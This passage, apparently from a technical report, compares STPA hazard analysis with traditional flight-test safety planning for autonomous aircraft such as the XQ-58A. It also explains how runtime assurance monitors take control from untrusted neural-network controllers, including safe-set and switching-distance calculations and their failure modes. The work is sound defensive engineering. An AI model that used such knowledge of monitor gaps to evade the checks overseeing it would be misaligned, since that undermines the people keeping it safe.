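| Ways the hazards could arise | 3 causes | 392 unsafe control actions |
| Procedures to prevent the hazards | 13 | 46 |
| Actions once a hazard occurs | 1 | 8 |
| Actions after an accident | None listed separately | 7 |

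Some of the difference comes from the plans' scope and how their procedures were counted. The traditional plan was meant to cover only hazards specific to the test, so the students had no reason to write a worksheet on flying into the ground, although they set a minimum altitude of 5,000 feet. Montes also turned several statements from the students' paragraphs on training and restrictions into separate numbered procedures. Some procedures appear in almost the same words in both plans, perhaps because both drew on the same older documents. STPA was therefore not the only source of the 46 procedures, and having three and a half times as many procedures does not show that the plan was safer by the same factor.

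The particular differences are more persuasive than the totals. The students' worksheet gave "error in autonomous pilot software" as one cause of a collision, which is true but tells a pilot little about what to avoid. Montes's plan included several more specific safeguards that the students' plan lacked:

- The algorithm could not handle a turn by the lead aircraft towards the wingman when the two were flying side by side. Montes prohibited the lead pilot from turning aggressively in that direction.
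- The lead pilot could send the wingman a request by pressing a button, but had no display to show that the wingman had received it. Montes required the two crews to confirm it with each other.
- The pilots typed in how far below the lead aircraft the wingman should fly. The panel needed an extra digit, and a pilot might not notice on the confirmation screen that it was missing. Montes had one pilot read the setting aloud to the other.
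- Turns could carry the wingman past its planned route. Montes kept the route and the holding points away from the edge of the airspace.

The corrective actions differed too. The students' worksheet called for the crew to carry out the appropriate emergency procedures. Montes's plan specified when the safety pilot should switch the algorithm off and what to do next, for example if neither crew could see the other aircraft within two nautical miles during a rejoin.

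This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from STPA. Montes was an experienced tester doing doctoral research on the method, while the students who wrote the other plan had a test to run. Montes found the missing display and the awkward panel by studying the design and talking to testers. A conscientious person could do that with a blank worksheet, although it is more likely to happen when the method requires the analyst to identify what feedback each controller receives. The actual test used the students' plan, so nobody learned whether crews could use the longer STPA plan in flight.

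The analysis's length is a drawback, because a remote pilot cannot brief 392 unsafe control actions before a flight. When Montes tried to label each procedure with the unsafe control actions behind it, practitioners at Edwards found the document ungainly, so most of that detail went into separate tables.

Montes also examined several hundred old hazard worksheets at Edwards and judged that only 40% named a hazard in STPA's sense. The rest named accidents, such as "mid-air collision", or particular causes. This finding depends on Montes's definitions, which the worksheets' writers were not required to follow, but it suggests that teams using the worksheet started their analyses at quite different points.

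A later MIT thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis as a Practical Tool for Comprehensive Flight Test Hazard Identification* (Eisen, 2024), extends the comparison to piloted aircraft. It compares the two methods' concepts and documents and applies STPA to an example test campaign. Eisen argues that traditional test hazard analysis relies on brainstorming and on supposedly similar past tests, and that teams often copy an old analysis in full and then edit it. Reviews can also become long and disjointed because nothing connects the separate worksheets. This explains well how people can overlook things when using a worksheet, but a busy team could copy an old STPA just as easily. Eisen's comparison also concerns how the methods are built, so it cannot show what two equally well-resourced teams would find.

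### Aviation authorities try the method

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports a larger trial in which specialists from several aviation authorities learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems. About 20 participants came from the FAA, and others from EASA, Brazil's civil aviation authority ANAC, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and NASA. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so most knew the conventional methods well.

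Other teams had already assessed the systems in the trial using standard methods, and some of the systems had since shown faults in service. The participants did their analyses without knowing about those faults, then compared their results with the original assessments and with the faults themselves. This is a fairer test than asking an analyst to explain a famous accident, because the participants could not work backwards from the answer.

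Thomas and Van Houdt report that participants found real flaws that professional teams had overlooked in designs, requirements, operations and the way people interacted with the systems. Every participant who answered said STPA was a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about people and automation. On every survey question, more than two-thirds of those who answered agreed.

However, most of the published findings are opinions. The principal findings do not include what proportion of the known faults the participants found or how many of their concerns were false alarms. The trial's organisers could also choose systems already known to contain an interesting flaw, whereas the original teams had to assess those systems before anyone knew about it. If the organisers mostly chose systems with the kinds of faults STPA is good at finding, the method would look better than it would on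 a random sample.

The survey answers about the Boeing 737 MAX deserve even less weight. Two of these airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Most participants believed that STPA would have caught the automation and human factors problems more reliably than current practice. They may be right, but they already knew what had happened, and some had missed some of the discussions about it.

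The people running the trial were not neutral either. Thomas co-wrote both the method's handbook and the XQ-58A study, and Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors. The participants gave their own views, not the official positions of their agencies. This doesn't make the flaws they found less real, but it is a reason for people with no stake in the result to repeat the trial.

The published evidence may also be biased. The participants observed that companies have little reason to show regulators the results of a new method if it finds problems that would otherwise go unnoticed. Some of the best evidence for STPA may therefore be in company files, along with records of projects where it took weeks and found nothing useful.

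### The method, the time and the people

In each of these trials, people who used STPA found things that earlier work had missed. But they were also taking a second look, usually with more time and sometimes with people who had not worked on the earlier analysis. Analysts who re-examine a complicated system will normally find something new, whatever method they use.

The amount of effort alone does not explain these findings well. A software engineer told Montes that certifying the airworthiness of a new software capability typically took designers six to eight months and 4,000 hours of work. If ten people had attended all 11 days of the XQ-58A sessions for eight hours a day, they would have spent 880 hours. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of work have different purposes, but it suggests that another 880 hours of checking the same criteria would not necessarily have revealed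 that the remote pilot could not tell who was flying.

The people involved are harder to rule out as an explanation for the findings. Some of the XQ-58A findings seem to depend more on the method than others.

| Finding | STPA question that exposes it | Who might have found it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Limiters pass dangerous combinations | When is an allowed command unsafe? | A flight control engineer who reviewed the limiters with the agent in mind |
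| The team cannot safely test the cut-off | None directly | Almost any experienced tester involved early enough |
| The pilot cannot tell whether the agent is in control | What feedback does this controller receive? | A human factors specialist, or a remote pilot in a realistic simulation |
| The scripted handover creates new risks | When is this safeguard itself unsafe? | Perhaps nobody, because people tend to trust a safeguard |

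The method seems to have contributed most to the last two findings. A diagram of the feedback to each controller shows where an arrow is missing, and analysts who ask the same questions about a safeguard as about everything else don't presume it is safe. The discovery of the inflexible cut-off seems to have come more from bringing testers and designers together, although they still needed an occasion to meet.

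Thomas and Van Houdt, who advocate STPA, say that a team typically needs an experienced facilitator, usually someone who has spent years leading large projects, and that success is limited without one. The Department of Defense similarly warns that the quality of results may vary widely with the analysts' expertise and the participation of specialists. A team whose only preparation is reading the handbook should therefore not expect to find 50 new issues.

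Even good analysts cannot ensure that a review board acts on the hazards they find. A safety officer told Montes about a test in which a fighter was to drop two new fuel tanks, one from each wing. The officer wanted the team to plan for one tank sticking, which would leave the aircraft unbalanced. The review board did not act on this because, according to the contractor's probability figures, both tanks were almost certain to drop. One tank stuck in flight, and the crew had no prepared response, though the aircraft landed safely. The officer had identified the hazard without STPA, but no process required the board to address it.

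To separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people using it, researchers would need to give two equally experienced teams the same documents, access to designers and number of days. One team would use STPA and the other a traditional worksheet with an equally good facilitator. Judges who did not know which team produced which results would then check them against known faults and count the misses and false alarms. The evidence so far suggests that STPA probably helps competent people find faults in commands, feedback and handovers, but nobody has run such a trial or measured how much it helps.

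A test team can decide whether to use the analysis without knowing the exact amount. Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, preferably in person, with the test team, operators and system specialists, and say it need not be the only method. If ten people spend five eight-hour days on the hypothetical $6 million jet at $150 an hour, the analysis costs $60,000, or 1% of the jet's price. To pay for itself in saved aircraft alone, it would have to reduce the chance of a crash by one percentage point. That would be hard to achieve for a few gentle flights over an empty range, where a shorter analysis may be enough. The full analysis is easier to justify when a new agent will fly near a crewed chase aircraft, because it could then save lives as well as the jet.

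## Choosing when to run the hazard analysis

A team that sets aside a week for STPA can still change the aircraft and its software if it runs the analysis early. If it waits until just before first flight, it knows exactly what it will fly but may be able to change only the procedures. The table compares four possible times to run the analysis for an autonomous aircraft. Most of the entries are judgments based on a handful of projects.

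| When | What the team knows | What it can still change | Who must attend | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During concept and design | The mission and the intended division of work between people and software | Almost everything, including who controls what and which sensors and displays they have | Designers, autonomy developers, future operators and a tester | Details of the tests; faults in software that nobody has written yet |
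| Alongside the airworthiness work | The detailed design, its known hazards and some ground test results | Software, displays and operating limits; hardware at a high cost | The same people plus airworthiness engineers | The test procedures, the chase aircraft and the habits of the actual crew |
| Between approval and first flight | The approved configuration, the test plan and the crew | Procedures, training and the order of tests; small parts of the software if time allows | Test director, remote pilot, chase pilot, range safety staff, and designers to answer questions | Better designs that the team no longer considers; behaviour that appears only in flight |
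| Before each new block of tests | Results from earlier flights and how the crew really works | The next tests and their limits; software for later blocks | The test team and someone who knows what has changed | Old assumptions that nobody checks again |

A landing example from Bowers and Thomas shows how the choice of remedies shrinks. While an uncrewed aircraft is still well above the runway, its software estimates the crosswind from sideslip, the angle between the aircraft's nose and its path through the air. If the estimate is too high, the software aborts the landing at once. The wind at the surface may be gentler, but the designers left out a ground measurement because they considered it redundant. As with the truck parked beside the runway, the operator gets reassurance from the ground and keeps requesting landings while the fuel runs down.

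Analysts who noticed this during design could ask for a wind sensor by the runway and a data link from it to the software. Programmers still writing the software could make it wait for a measurement at lower altitude, or give low fuel priority over a doubtful crosswind estimate. After approval, the practical remedy would probably be a procedure telling the operator when to use the command that forces a landing. That might work, but the operator would have to overrule the software with little fuel left and without seeing its crosswind estimate on the display.

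### Analysis before there is an aircraft

STPA does not require a finished design. *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming* (Robertson, 2019), an MIT master's thesis supervised by Leveson, analysed an uncrewed wingman that the Air Force Research Laboratory still hoped to develop for fighter pilots. The analysis produced safety requirements that trace back to hazards and losses. If a designer later wants to drop a requirement to save weight or money, the trace shows what it was meant to prevent.

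Like Pšenička and colleagues, Robertson criticised earlier analyses for concentrating on reliability. The thesis also covered security, since an enemy who gained access to the wingman's images or communications could make the mission fail. A team can address such weaknesses cheaply while the communications are still being designed.

The wingman that Montes analysed at the Test Pilot School had already reached the test stage, so Montes could deal with the lead pilot's missing display only by having the two crews confirm each request with each other. An analyst at the concept stage could have made the display a requirement, and the crews would not have needed to confirm requests by radio.

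A concept-stage analysis can also settle who has authority over the aircraft at each moment. The analysts look for times when two controllers might both think they are in charge, or when neither does. But the diagram shows only what people intend to build. The radio delay and the chase aircraft's position are still unknown, and the designers may change their plans without telling the analysts. Robertson's thesis shows that this analysis can be done for a planned aircraft, but not how many of the resulting requirements would still apply at first flight.

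### Analysis alongside the airworthiness work

When airworthiness engineers assess the design, they already have much of the information that an STPA team needs. They can also turn a finding into an operating limit in the flight release, which carries more weight than a line in a briefing. Certification specialists have at least considered using STPA at this stage, because the aviation authorities evaluated it for both aircraft development and safety assessment in the trial sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration.

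Airworthiness findings keep arriving, which makes it hard to time the hazard analysis. Demsher's advice to have the final assessments before the safety review makes sense for the review, but if an STPA team waits for them before starting its analysis, its findings will come too late to influence them. The team would do better to start with the drafts, list its assumptions and check them when the final versions arrive.

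### The case for waiting until after approval

A late hazard analysis covers the aircraft the team will fly. By then the engineers have settled its configuration and limits, so the analysts don't spend time on a display that the designers later replace. The test procedures also exist, at least in draft, so an analyst can ask what happens if the test director calls for the next test point while the remote pilot is still taking control.

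After design, the people who will fly are also available for the analysis. A remote pilot can explain that the takeover switch is awkward to reach during a turn, and a chase pilot can say how close the cameras need to be. During design, other people would have to guess these details.

Montes argues more broadly for analysis at the test stage because that is when a design is first put into operation. Testing creates some hazards, which the test team can deal with directly. The team may also discover design hazards that will remain when the aircraft enters service, and it can report these to the developers and users. On this view, even an analysis done late relative to the first flight can identify hazards before the aircraft enters service.

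Late findings can lead to design changes as well as procedures. According to the abstract published by MIT AeroAstro, the XQ-58A analysis led to practical improvements in the technology, the planning and the flight test. Some parts of a design may still be changeable even when engineers describe it as fixed.

Waiting to run the hazard analysis is easiest to defend when most of the system is old. The Dutch team's model aircraft reused 106 of the 124 parts of its predecessor, which had already flown. An analysis at the start of the project would have covered much the same aircraft, but not the new ground procedures. Waiting is much harder to defend for an aircraft whose main new feature is the software that flies it.

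### The case against waiting

McCafferty and Bumgardner observe that by flight test it is often too late to affect the design, so the test team has to find other ways to prevent hazards. These are usually procedures, and the crew has to remember all of them. If a crew carries out each of 20 procedures correctly on 99% of flights, and the mistakes are independent, it will get at least one wrong on about 18% of flights (1 − 0.99²⁰). A software limit avoids mistakes caused by crew fatigue or distraction, although it can have faults of its own.

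Procedures can also spoil the test. For example, keeping the chase aircraft several miles away would spoil it. The team might have needed less distance if the designers had given the agent the chase aircraft's position.

Schedule pressure makes faults harder to report as the flight approaches. Six months before the flight, a designer can treat a fault in the handover between the agent and the remote pilot as an interesting problem to solve. Reporting the same fault a week before the flight takes more courage because the programme may lose its place on the test range, even though the fault is just as dangerous. People may also honestly decide that a scenario is too unlikely to mention.

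The XQ-58A team did report many problems shortly before its flight, so the pressure doesn't always stop people from reporting them. But the number of problems a team reports doesn't show whether its members withheld others. A commander could reduce the pressure by agreeing before the workshop which kinds of finding would postpone the flight. For example, the commander might agree to wait for a software fix if the alternative depends on the remote pilot reacting within three seconds.

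Bowers and Thomas recommend running STPA during design, even though their own late analysis was productive. For the XQ-58A, it isn't obvious which design phase that would mean, because the aircraft and its agents came from separate programmes. The engineers who designed the aircraft's automatic cut-off may not have known what kind of software it would have to stop. The best time for the analysis was probably when someone decided to combine the two, before engineers settled how they would connect. Programmes that buy an aircraft from one company and autonomy from another will often be in this position, and they should treat the decision to combine them as the start of a new design.

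### Testing as a continuum

Under the Department of Defense's continuum, testing starts earlier and continues after fielding. It should also happen as often as the system changes, and inform decisions throughout development as well as the major decisions about whether a programme may proceed. The department acknowledges the conflict between producing results quickly and making them trustworthy.

Within the continuum, the department recommends testing in cycles that start small:

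1. Engineers run large batches of simulations on one component, such as the software that detects targets and the camera that supplies its pictures.
2. They set aside the conditions in which the component always succeeds or always fails, because further tests there would teach them little.
3. They use the remaining conditions for slower, more realistic tests.
4. If the realistic results disagree with the simulations, they correct the models and repeat the simulations.
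5. They add more components or harder conditions and begin again.

These cycles sit inside a larger process that still runs from requirements to fielding, with testers involved from the start. Each new component brings new commands and feedback, so the cycles are good times to revisit the hazard analysis. Testing and hazard analysis can also inform each other. For example, simulations might show that a vehicle detector often fails at dusk. The team could use STPA to determine whether that matters, as it would if the detector were the only thing that stops the aircraft from landing on an occupied runway. The team could then focus its next realistic tests on landings at dusk.

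The guidebook does not specify whether hazard analysis should come before or after early flights, though. It puts STPA under test planning, which suggests a fairly late start, but it also says that many of its methods are useful at several stages. It describes STPA as a guide to both design and testing, and its instructions let analysts draw either the existing system or the one they intend to build. Yet STPA is not among the 17 methods it lists for adapting to the continuum. A programme could therefore follow the guidebook and still run STPA only once, a month before first flight.

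*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which concerns advanced AI systems in general, points out that analysts can apply STPA incrementally. The three XQ-58A sessions were already suited to this, because they began with the aircraft alone and added the agent later. A new programme could spread the sessions out, holding the one on the aircraft during design, the one with the agent when engineers connect it to the aircraft, and the last when the test procedures are ready.

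### What happens between blocks of tests

Demsher says that a team with a large, complex test plan may divide its safety plan into smaller ones that match the phases of the project. This gives the team a reason to analyse each phase separately, but it must also explain clearly how each phase leads to the next. Otherwise reviewers may not be able to identify the hazards, and the board may have to cancel its meeting.

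The review timetable limits how much the results of one test block can inform the hazard analysis for the next. At Edwards, reviewers ideally receive the finished package 33 days before a test. If the first block lasts four weeks and the second follows immediately, the package for the second block has to go out five days before the first block begins, so it can't include any results from those flights.

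If the team wants to use three weeks of results from the first block, and manages to write them up as it goes, it can send the package on day 21 and start the second block on day 54. The aircraft sits idle for almost four weeks after the first block ends on day 28. A team that can't accept a gap that long should at least hold a short meeting between blocks to check the flight results against the assumptions in the second package. If the remote pilot needed nine seconds to take over and the analysis in the package used four, the team should change the package before the next flight.

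### A schedule worked backwards from first flight

The hypothetical uncrewed jet is due to fly with new autonomy software for the first time on a Monday. During an STPA workshop, the team discovers that the software always turns left at the range boundary, possibly toward the chase aircraft. The team wants the software to receive the chase aircraft's position and turn away from it. The developers need four weeks to write the change and three weeks to test it in the simulator and on the ground. Airworthiness engineers then need two weeks to assess it, for a total of nine weeks.

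The schedule below combines Demsher's ideal timetable for a review with two workshop lengths from Bowers and Thomas: the five-day minimum they recommend and the 11 days they used. It assumes that the 11 days fall in three consecutive weeks, in sessions of four, five and two days. The figures in the first three rows are calendar days before first flight.

| | Early start, 5-day workshop | Late start, 5-day workshop | Late start, 11 days of workshops |
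|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis begins | 182 | 56 | 56 |
| Analysis ends | 178 | 52 | 41 |
| Reviewers receive the finished package | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Time left for a fix before then | 145 days (nearly 21 weeks) | 19 days (under 3 weeks) | 8 days (just over 1 week) |

With the early start, the team can finish the nine-week fix with more than 11 weeks left. It could use some of that time to check whether the new turn creates a different hazard, for instance if the chase pilot changes sides just as the jet begins to turn.

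With the late start, developers who began the fix on the Monday after the five-day workshop would finish 11 days after the planned first flight. If the reviewers then needed their full 33 days, the jet would fly about six weeks late. The reviewers could shorten the delay by examining the planned change while the developers were writing it, but the team would still miss its planned date. Most teams would probably tell the chase pilot to stay on the right instead of delaying the flight.

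The longer late analysis may well find more, but it leaves even less time to act on the findings. The team also has to write its safety plan and collect signatures in those eight days.

Developers can finish some fixes even if the hazard analysis starts late. If they can correct a misleading label on the remote pilot's display in a week and test the correction in another, they can finish within the 19 days. Autonomy developers who update their software every week might write the boundary change much faster than in this example. They would still have to test it, and the airworthiness engineers would have to decide whether it affects their approval.

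Demsher warns that the timetable varies greatly with the size and risk of the test and the availability of people, so a real team should allow more time. The wing commander can give an urgent test priority over other programmes, and the wing can then save time by combining the technical and safety reviews, but the team still has to meet all the documentation and review requirements. A team can change its package after the reviewers have signed, but the chair of the board decides how much further review the change needs and may withdraw the signature.

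Showing reviewers the drafts early is an easy way to save time. Demsher recommends this especially for highly technical hazards, such as loss of control, and says it does not necessarily compromise the reviewers' independence. An engineer who sees the boundary hazard ten weeks before the flight can ask about the chase aircraft while the developers still have time to make changes.

### How to choose

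An estimate of how long the likely fixes would take is the most useful guide to timing the analysis. If a serious finding would probably mean retraining a neural network or changing how it connects to the autopilot, the analysis should happen before the programme freezes the design of those parts. If the team cannot change the design, as with a leased aircraft, an early analysis should concentrate on what the team can still choose, such as the limits it sets, the displays it adds and the conditions under which the autonomy may take control.

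For a new autonomous aircraft, the best plan is probably to hold a main session during design or integration and a shorter one once the crew and procedures are in place. Assuming, as before, ten people at $150 an hour, a two-day second session would cost $24,000. If the team can afford only one session, I would hold it early when the autonomy is new, and late when the system is familiar but the test procedures are new.

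 A team that discovers it is already late should still run the analysis, because a procedure is better than an unrecognised hazard.

Not every test needs STPA. Demsher's questions for deciding whether a test carries negligible risk are also a reasonable guide to whether a short traditional worksheet is enough:

- Are the test procedure and its safeguards mature?
- Is the crew trained, qualified and in practice?
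- Does the test use any abnormal or emergency procedures?
- Could a malfunction of the item under test force the crew to use an emergency procedure to recover the aircraft?

Demsher's examples of suitable tests include checks of special instruments and of whether non-critical hardware or software fits and works. On an autonomous aircraft, a team might let new software receive sensor data and record the commands it would have given, while the proven autopilot flies. If engineers have confirmed that the software can't send anything to the autopilot or slow its computer, an experienced team could probably complete a worksheet for the flight in an afternoon. Before connecting the software's commands to the autopilot, the team needs to do the longer analysis, in which it can use the recordings from those flights.

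## Limits and takeovers that protect the test while it runs

Once a team connects new autonomy software to the autopilot, a bad command can move the aircraft. The hazard analysis covers some bad commands, but nobody can list everything a learned controller might do, so the team also needs safeguards that work during the flight whatever the software does.

### From simulation to the real aircraft

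The software should be tested first where its mistakes would do little harm. The Department of Defense suggests starting in simulation, then moving to a cheap small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to a fighter that stands in for the final aircraft (a surrogate), and only then to the final aircraft. One surrogate is the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly with a safety pilot on board.

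A good surrogate is an aircraft that engineers already understand. If it turns the wrong way, the new software is the likely cause, whereas on a new aircraft the cause could as easily be the airframe or the wiring.

Flying a surrogate also shows where the simulator is wrong. According to the defence magazine ADBR, flights of several algorithms on the X-62A produced no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. Such differences are easier to deal with when a pilot can take the controls.

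A team can also mix real and simulated aircraft in one flight. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues planned to do this with a neural network flying in formation, which their STPA covered. The lead aircraft could be a computer model, a simulated aircraft flown by a person on the ground, or a real jet, and the wingman would receive the lead's position in each case. With a simulated lead, an error in the network's approach would not cause a collision between the two.

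These steps take time, even for a familiar aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that ground tests and simulation went back to 2024. The modified jets made airworthiness flights in June, and the agent took control in July. A test pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch the agent off.

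The last step in the build-up removes that pilot, so a clean record on a crewed surrogate is partly due to a safeguard that the final aircraft will not have. The Department of Defense also warns that a surrogate may differ too much from the final aircraft for every result to carry over. The team should repeat at least some of the early, gentle tests on the final aircraft.

### How runtime assurance takes control

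In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance. Auto GCAS had to detect that the jet was about to hit the ground, but it did not have to determine why the pilot was diving.

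The same arrangement can supervise a neural network. Many times a second, it goes through these steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command, such as a roll to the right.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft and checks whether the backup controller could still recover from there.
3. If it could, the switching rule passes the command to the aircraft unchanged. If not, the rule gives control to the backup controller.
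4. The backup controller flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have studied thoroughly, such as a level turn away from the boundary.
5. The switching rule decides when to give control back.

In an "unlatched" system, the untrusted controller gets control back as soon as the danger has passed. A "latched" system returns control only after a further condition is met, such as a person's approval. Latching seems better for the first flights of new software because it gives the team time to find out what went wrong and prevents the software from immediately flying back toward the boundary.

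Switching is the simplest method, but it can be abrupt. Other systems filter the command instead, changing it only as much as safety requires. For example, if the network commands a steep turn towards another aircraft, a filter might make the turn shallower.

Command limits and automatic cut-offs like the XQ-58A's are simpler still, because they don't predict where the aircraft will go. They are useful but can miss dangers that arise inside the limits.

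Runtime assurance is attractive because engineers need to prove only the monitor, the switching rule and the backup, which can all be much simpler than the network. But a monitor protects the aircraft only from dangers that someone has defined for it, and the Department of Defense lists defining the safety boundary as a significant challenge. The department therefore overstates the benefit when it says runtime assurance allows safe exploration of complex behaviour without the risk of catastrophic failures.

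### Why the switch has to come early

An aircraft can be within all its limits yet certain to break one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of a car driving at 100 miles an hour towards a wall two feet away. The car has not hit the wall, but no driver could stop it in time.

If the car's brakes can slow it by *a* metres per second every second, it can stop within a distance *d* only if its speed *v* satisfies v² ≤ 2ad. At 30 m/s, braking at 8 m/s², the car needs about 56 metres. If a monitor triggers the brakes only 40 metres from the wall, the car can't stop in time, even though it is still on the road and its brakes work perfectly.

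For an aircraft, let *x* be its state, including position, speed, heading and bank. Let h(x) be the margin to the nearest limit, so that h(x) is negative once the aircraft has broken one. Let φ(t, x) be the state that the aircraft would reach if the backup controller took over at *x* and flew for *t* seconds. The safe set *S* is then:

S = {x : h(φ(t, x)) ≥ 0 for every t ≥ 0}

A state is safe, and so belongs to *S*, if the backup could take over now and never break a limit. The monitor has to switch from the untrusted controller to the backup while the aircraft is still in *S*, where a recovery exists by definition. If it switches later, the backup may fail even if it does everything correctly.

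A computer can simulate a recovery only for a limited time, such as the next 30 seconds, and check that the vehicle ends in a state it can maintain. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its recovery might end with it circling well inside the range. Somebody still has to make sure that the circle is clear of traffic and that the aircraft has enough fuel to keep flying it.

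The safe set depends on the backup manoeuvre as well as the aircraft. If engineers choose a gentler turn, the safe set shrinks, because the aircraft has to start turning sooner. The safe set also depends on the accuracy of the prediction, which usually decreases the further ahead the monitor predicts.

### How far from the boundary the monitor must act

Suppose an aircraft is flying straight at a range boundary at 150 m/s, and its backup manoeuvre is a level turn at 60 degrees of bank. It takes two seconds for the monitor to detect the problem, switch controllers and get the aircraft into the turn. The distance it needs is:

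D = vt + v²/(g tan φ)

Here *v* is speed, *t* is the delay, *g* is 9.81 m/s² and φ is now the bank angle. During the delay the aircraft travels 150 × 2 = 300 metres. The radius of the turn is 150²/(9.81 × 1.732), or about 1,320 metres, and the aircraft moves that much closer to the boundary before it is flying parallel to it. The monitor must therefore act at least 1,620 metres from the boundary.

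Small changes to the assumptions matter, as these rounded figures show.

| Change | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,620 m |
| One more second of delay | 1,770 m |
| 10% more speed | 1,930 m |
| A 20 m/s wind blowing towards the boundary | 1,950 m |
| 45 degrees of bank instead of 60 | 2,590 m |

One more second takes up another 150 metres. Planning for this would make little difference on a range 20 kilometres wide, but on a range 5 kilometres wide, with a monitor guarding both sides, it would shrink the usable strip by 17%, from about 1,760 metres to 1,460.

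The extra second matters much more if nobody knows about it. With the monitor set at 1,620 metres and a true delay of three seconds, the aircraft overshoots the boundary by about 150 metres and stays outside for more than eight seconds. The calculation should therefore use the longest delay the team has measured and add a buffer for errors in position, wind and the turn.

The radius grows with the square of the speed, so a team that clears its monitor at one speed and then flies faster needs to redo the calculation.

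The calculation also shows why a remote pilot may be a poor backup for the monitor. Suppose the pilot sees that the monitor has not acted at 1,620 metres, then needs nine seconds to take over and start the turn. By then the aircraft has only 270 metres left for a turn that needs 1,320. To leave room for this pilot, the monitor would have to act at least 2,670 metres from the boundary. On the wider range, the added protection is probably worth the lost flying space.

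### What a formation flight would require

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues used STPA to identify requirements for such safeguards before anyone built them. Their hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", would use the X-62A or a modified Learjet. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly the wingman from a distance into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The test would take place by day in good weather, and the lead would fly planned manoeuvres.

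The wingman would have three layers of protection. A runtime assurance filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the range. An envelope protection monitor would return control to the safety pilot if airspeed, roll rate, load or another monitored quantity passed its limit. The safety pilot could also take over at any time.

These layers can interfere with each other. The envelope monitor disconnects the filter along with the network, because both are part of the experiment. If the filter turned hard to avoid the lead and exceeded a load limit, the envelope monitor would hand the aircraft to the safety pilot mid-turn. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues therefore required the filter to work within the envelope monitor's limits, but left open how much buffer it would need.

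The network would also have some softer rules that the filter would not enforce. For example, within 500 feet of the lead, it should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail and stay no higher than the lead, so that the safety pilot could keep the lead in sight. The analysis required someone to tell the safety pilot that the filter did not enforce these rules, because a pilot who thought it did might wait for it to intervene.

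Several of the other requirements would suit almost any test of new autonomy:

- The control selector, which chooses whose commands reach the aircraft, gives control to the safety pilot if the filter's signal disappears.
- The filter finishes each calculation in time for the next command, and the network, filter and aircraft use the same clock.
- The filter alerts the pilot if it cannot find a safe command.
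- The crew's control panel checks that a new boundary is plausible and warns the crew before they switch on a filter when the aircraft is already too close to the lead or outside the range.
- The pilot ends the test after becoming distracted or losing sight of the lead for too long.
- The crew reviews the limits of both automatic systems before every flight, so that the pilot does not take over too early and waste the test.

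The fourth requirement is easy to overlook. A filter normally starts from a safe state and keeps the aircraft there. If someone switches it off, flies past a limit and switches it back on, recovery may be impossible.

Many of the remaining requirements call for the crew to follow a contingency plan. If the lead's position reports stopped, for instance, the wingman might hold its course, circle or return to base. Some of these choices are better than others when the lead is 200 feet away, so the requirement provides no protection until someone chooses one and checks it. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues acknowledge that writing the plans would be difficult, and they describe their requirements as early work. The analysis is useful mainly as a list of questions to ask before building the safeguards.

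### Deciding in advance when to stop

Abort criteria are conditions, agreed before the flight, under which the crew stops a test. They matter because stopping means losing test time, and a crew that has waited weeks for a place on the range will be tempted to let the software run for another few seconds.

In the Have Leash plan, the ground station, the lead pilot and the wingman's safety pilot can each stop the test, and the safety pilot makes the final decision on the wingman's safety. If another aircraft comes close, the safety pilot flies the wingman until the other aircraft has gone. If conditions go beyond what the team planned for, both pilots take control and end the test.

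The plan depends on someone noticing such conditions. This is reasonable for a cloud or an unexpected aircraft, but less so for a position reading that drifts slowly and looks normal on every screen. A useful abort criterion therefore describes something that a particular person can see. It also specifies the response, because "stop" can mean pausing the test, taking control or ending the flight.

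For the hypothetical uncrewed jet, some of the criteria might look like this.

| Condition | Who watches for it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The jet has not begun its turn at the agreed distance | Remote pilot | The remote pilot takes control and turns the jet |
| The jet's reported position disagrees with range radar | Control room engineer | The engineer calls for a takeover, and the remote pilot steers by radar |
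| The control link becomes too slow for manual flying | Control room engineer | The remote pilot selects the proven autopilot, which flies the jet to a holding area |
| The chase pilot loses sight of the jet | Chase pilot | The chase aircraft moves away on an agreed heading, and the remote pilot takes control |
| The monitor intervenes when nobody expected it to | Remote pilot | The autonomy stays off until the team can explain why |

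When the link is slow, a remote pilot who takes over by hand could make things worse, so the best controller is one that doesn't need the link. The team should also check that every stop leaves the aircraft somewhere safe, including a stop in the middle of an avoidance turn.

### What recent flights have shown

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, March 2026) reports the most detailed recent results. It covers tests of a runtime assurance system called Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024. A human pilot acted as the untrusted controller and deliberately tried to break the limits.

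Guardrails does not switch suddenly to its backup. It blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft has plenty of room to recover, and it rises to 1 as that room runs out. Suppose the pilot commands a roll towards the boundary at 40 degrees per second and the backup commands 20 degrees per second the other way. When λ is 0.25, the aircraft still rolls towards the boundary, at 25 degrees per second. When λ is 0.8, it rolls away at 8 degrees per second, even though the pilot is holding the same stick input.

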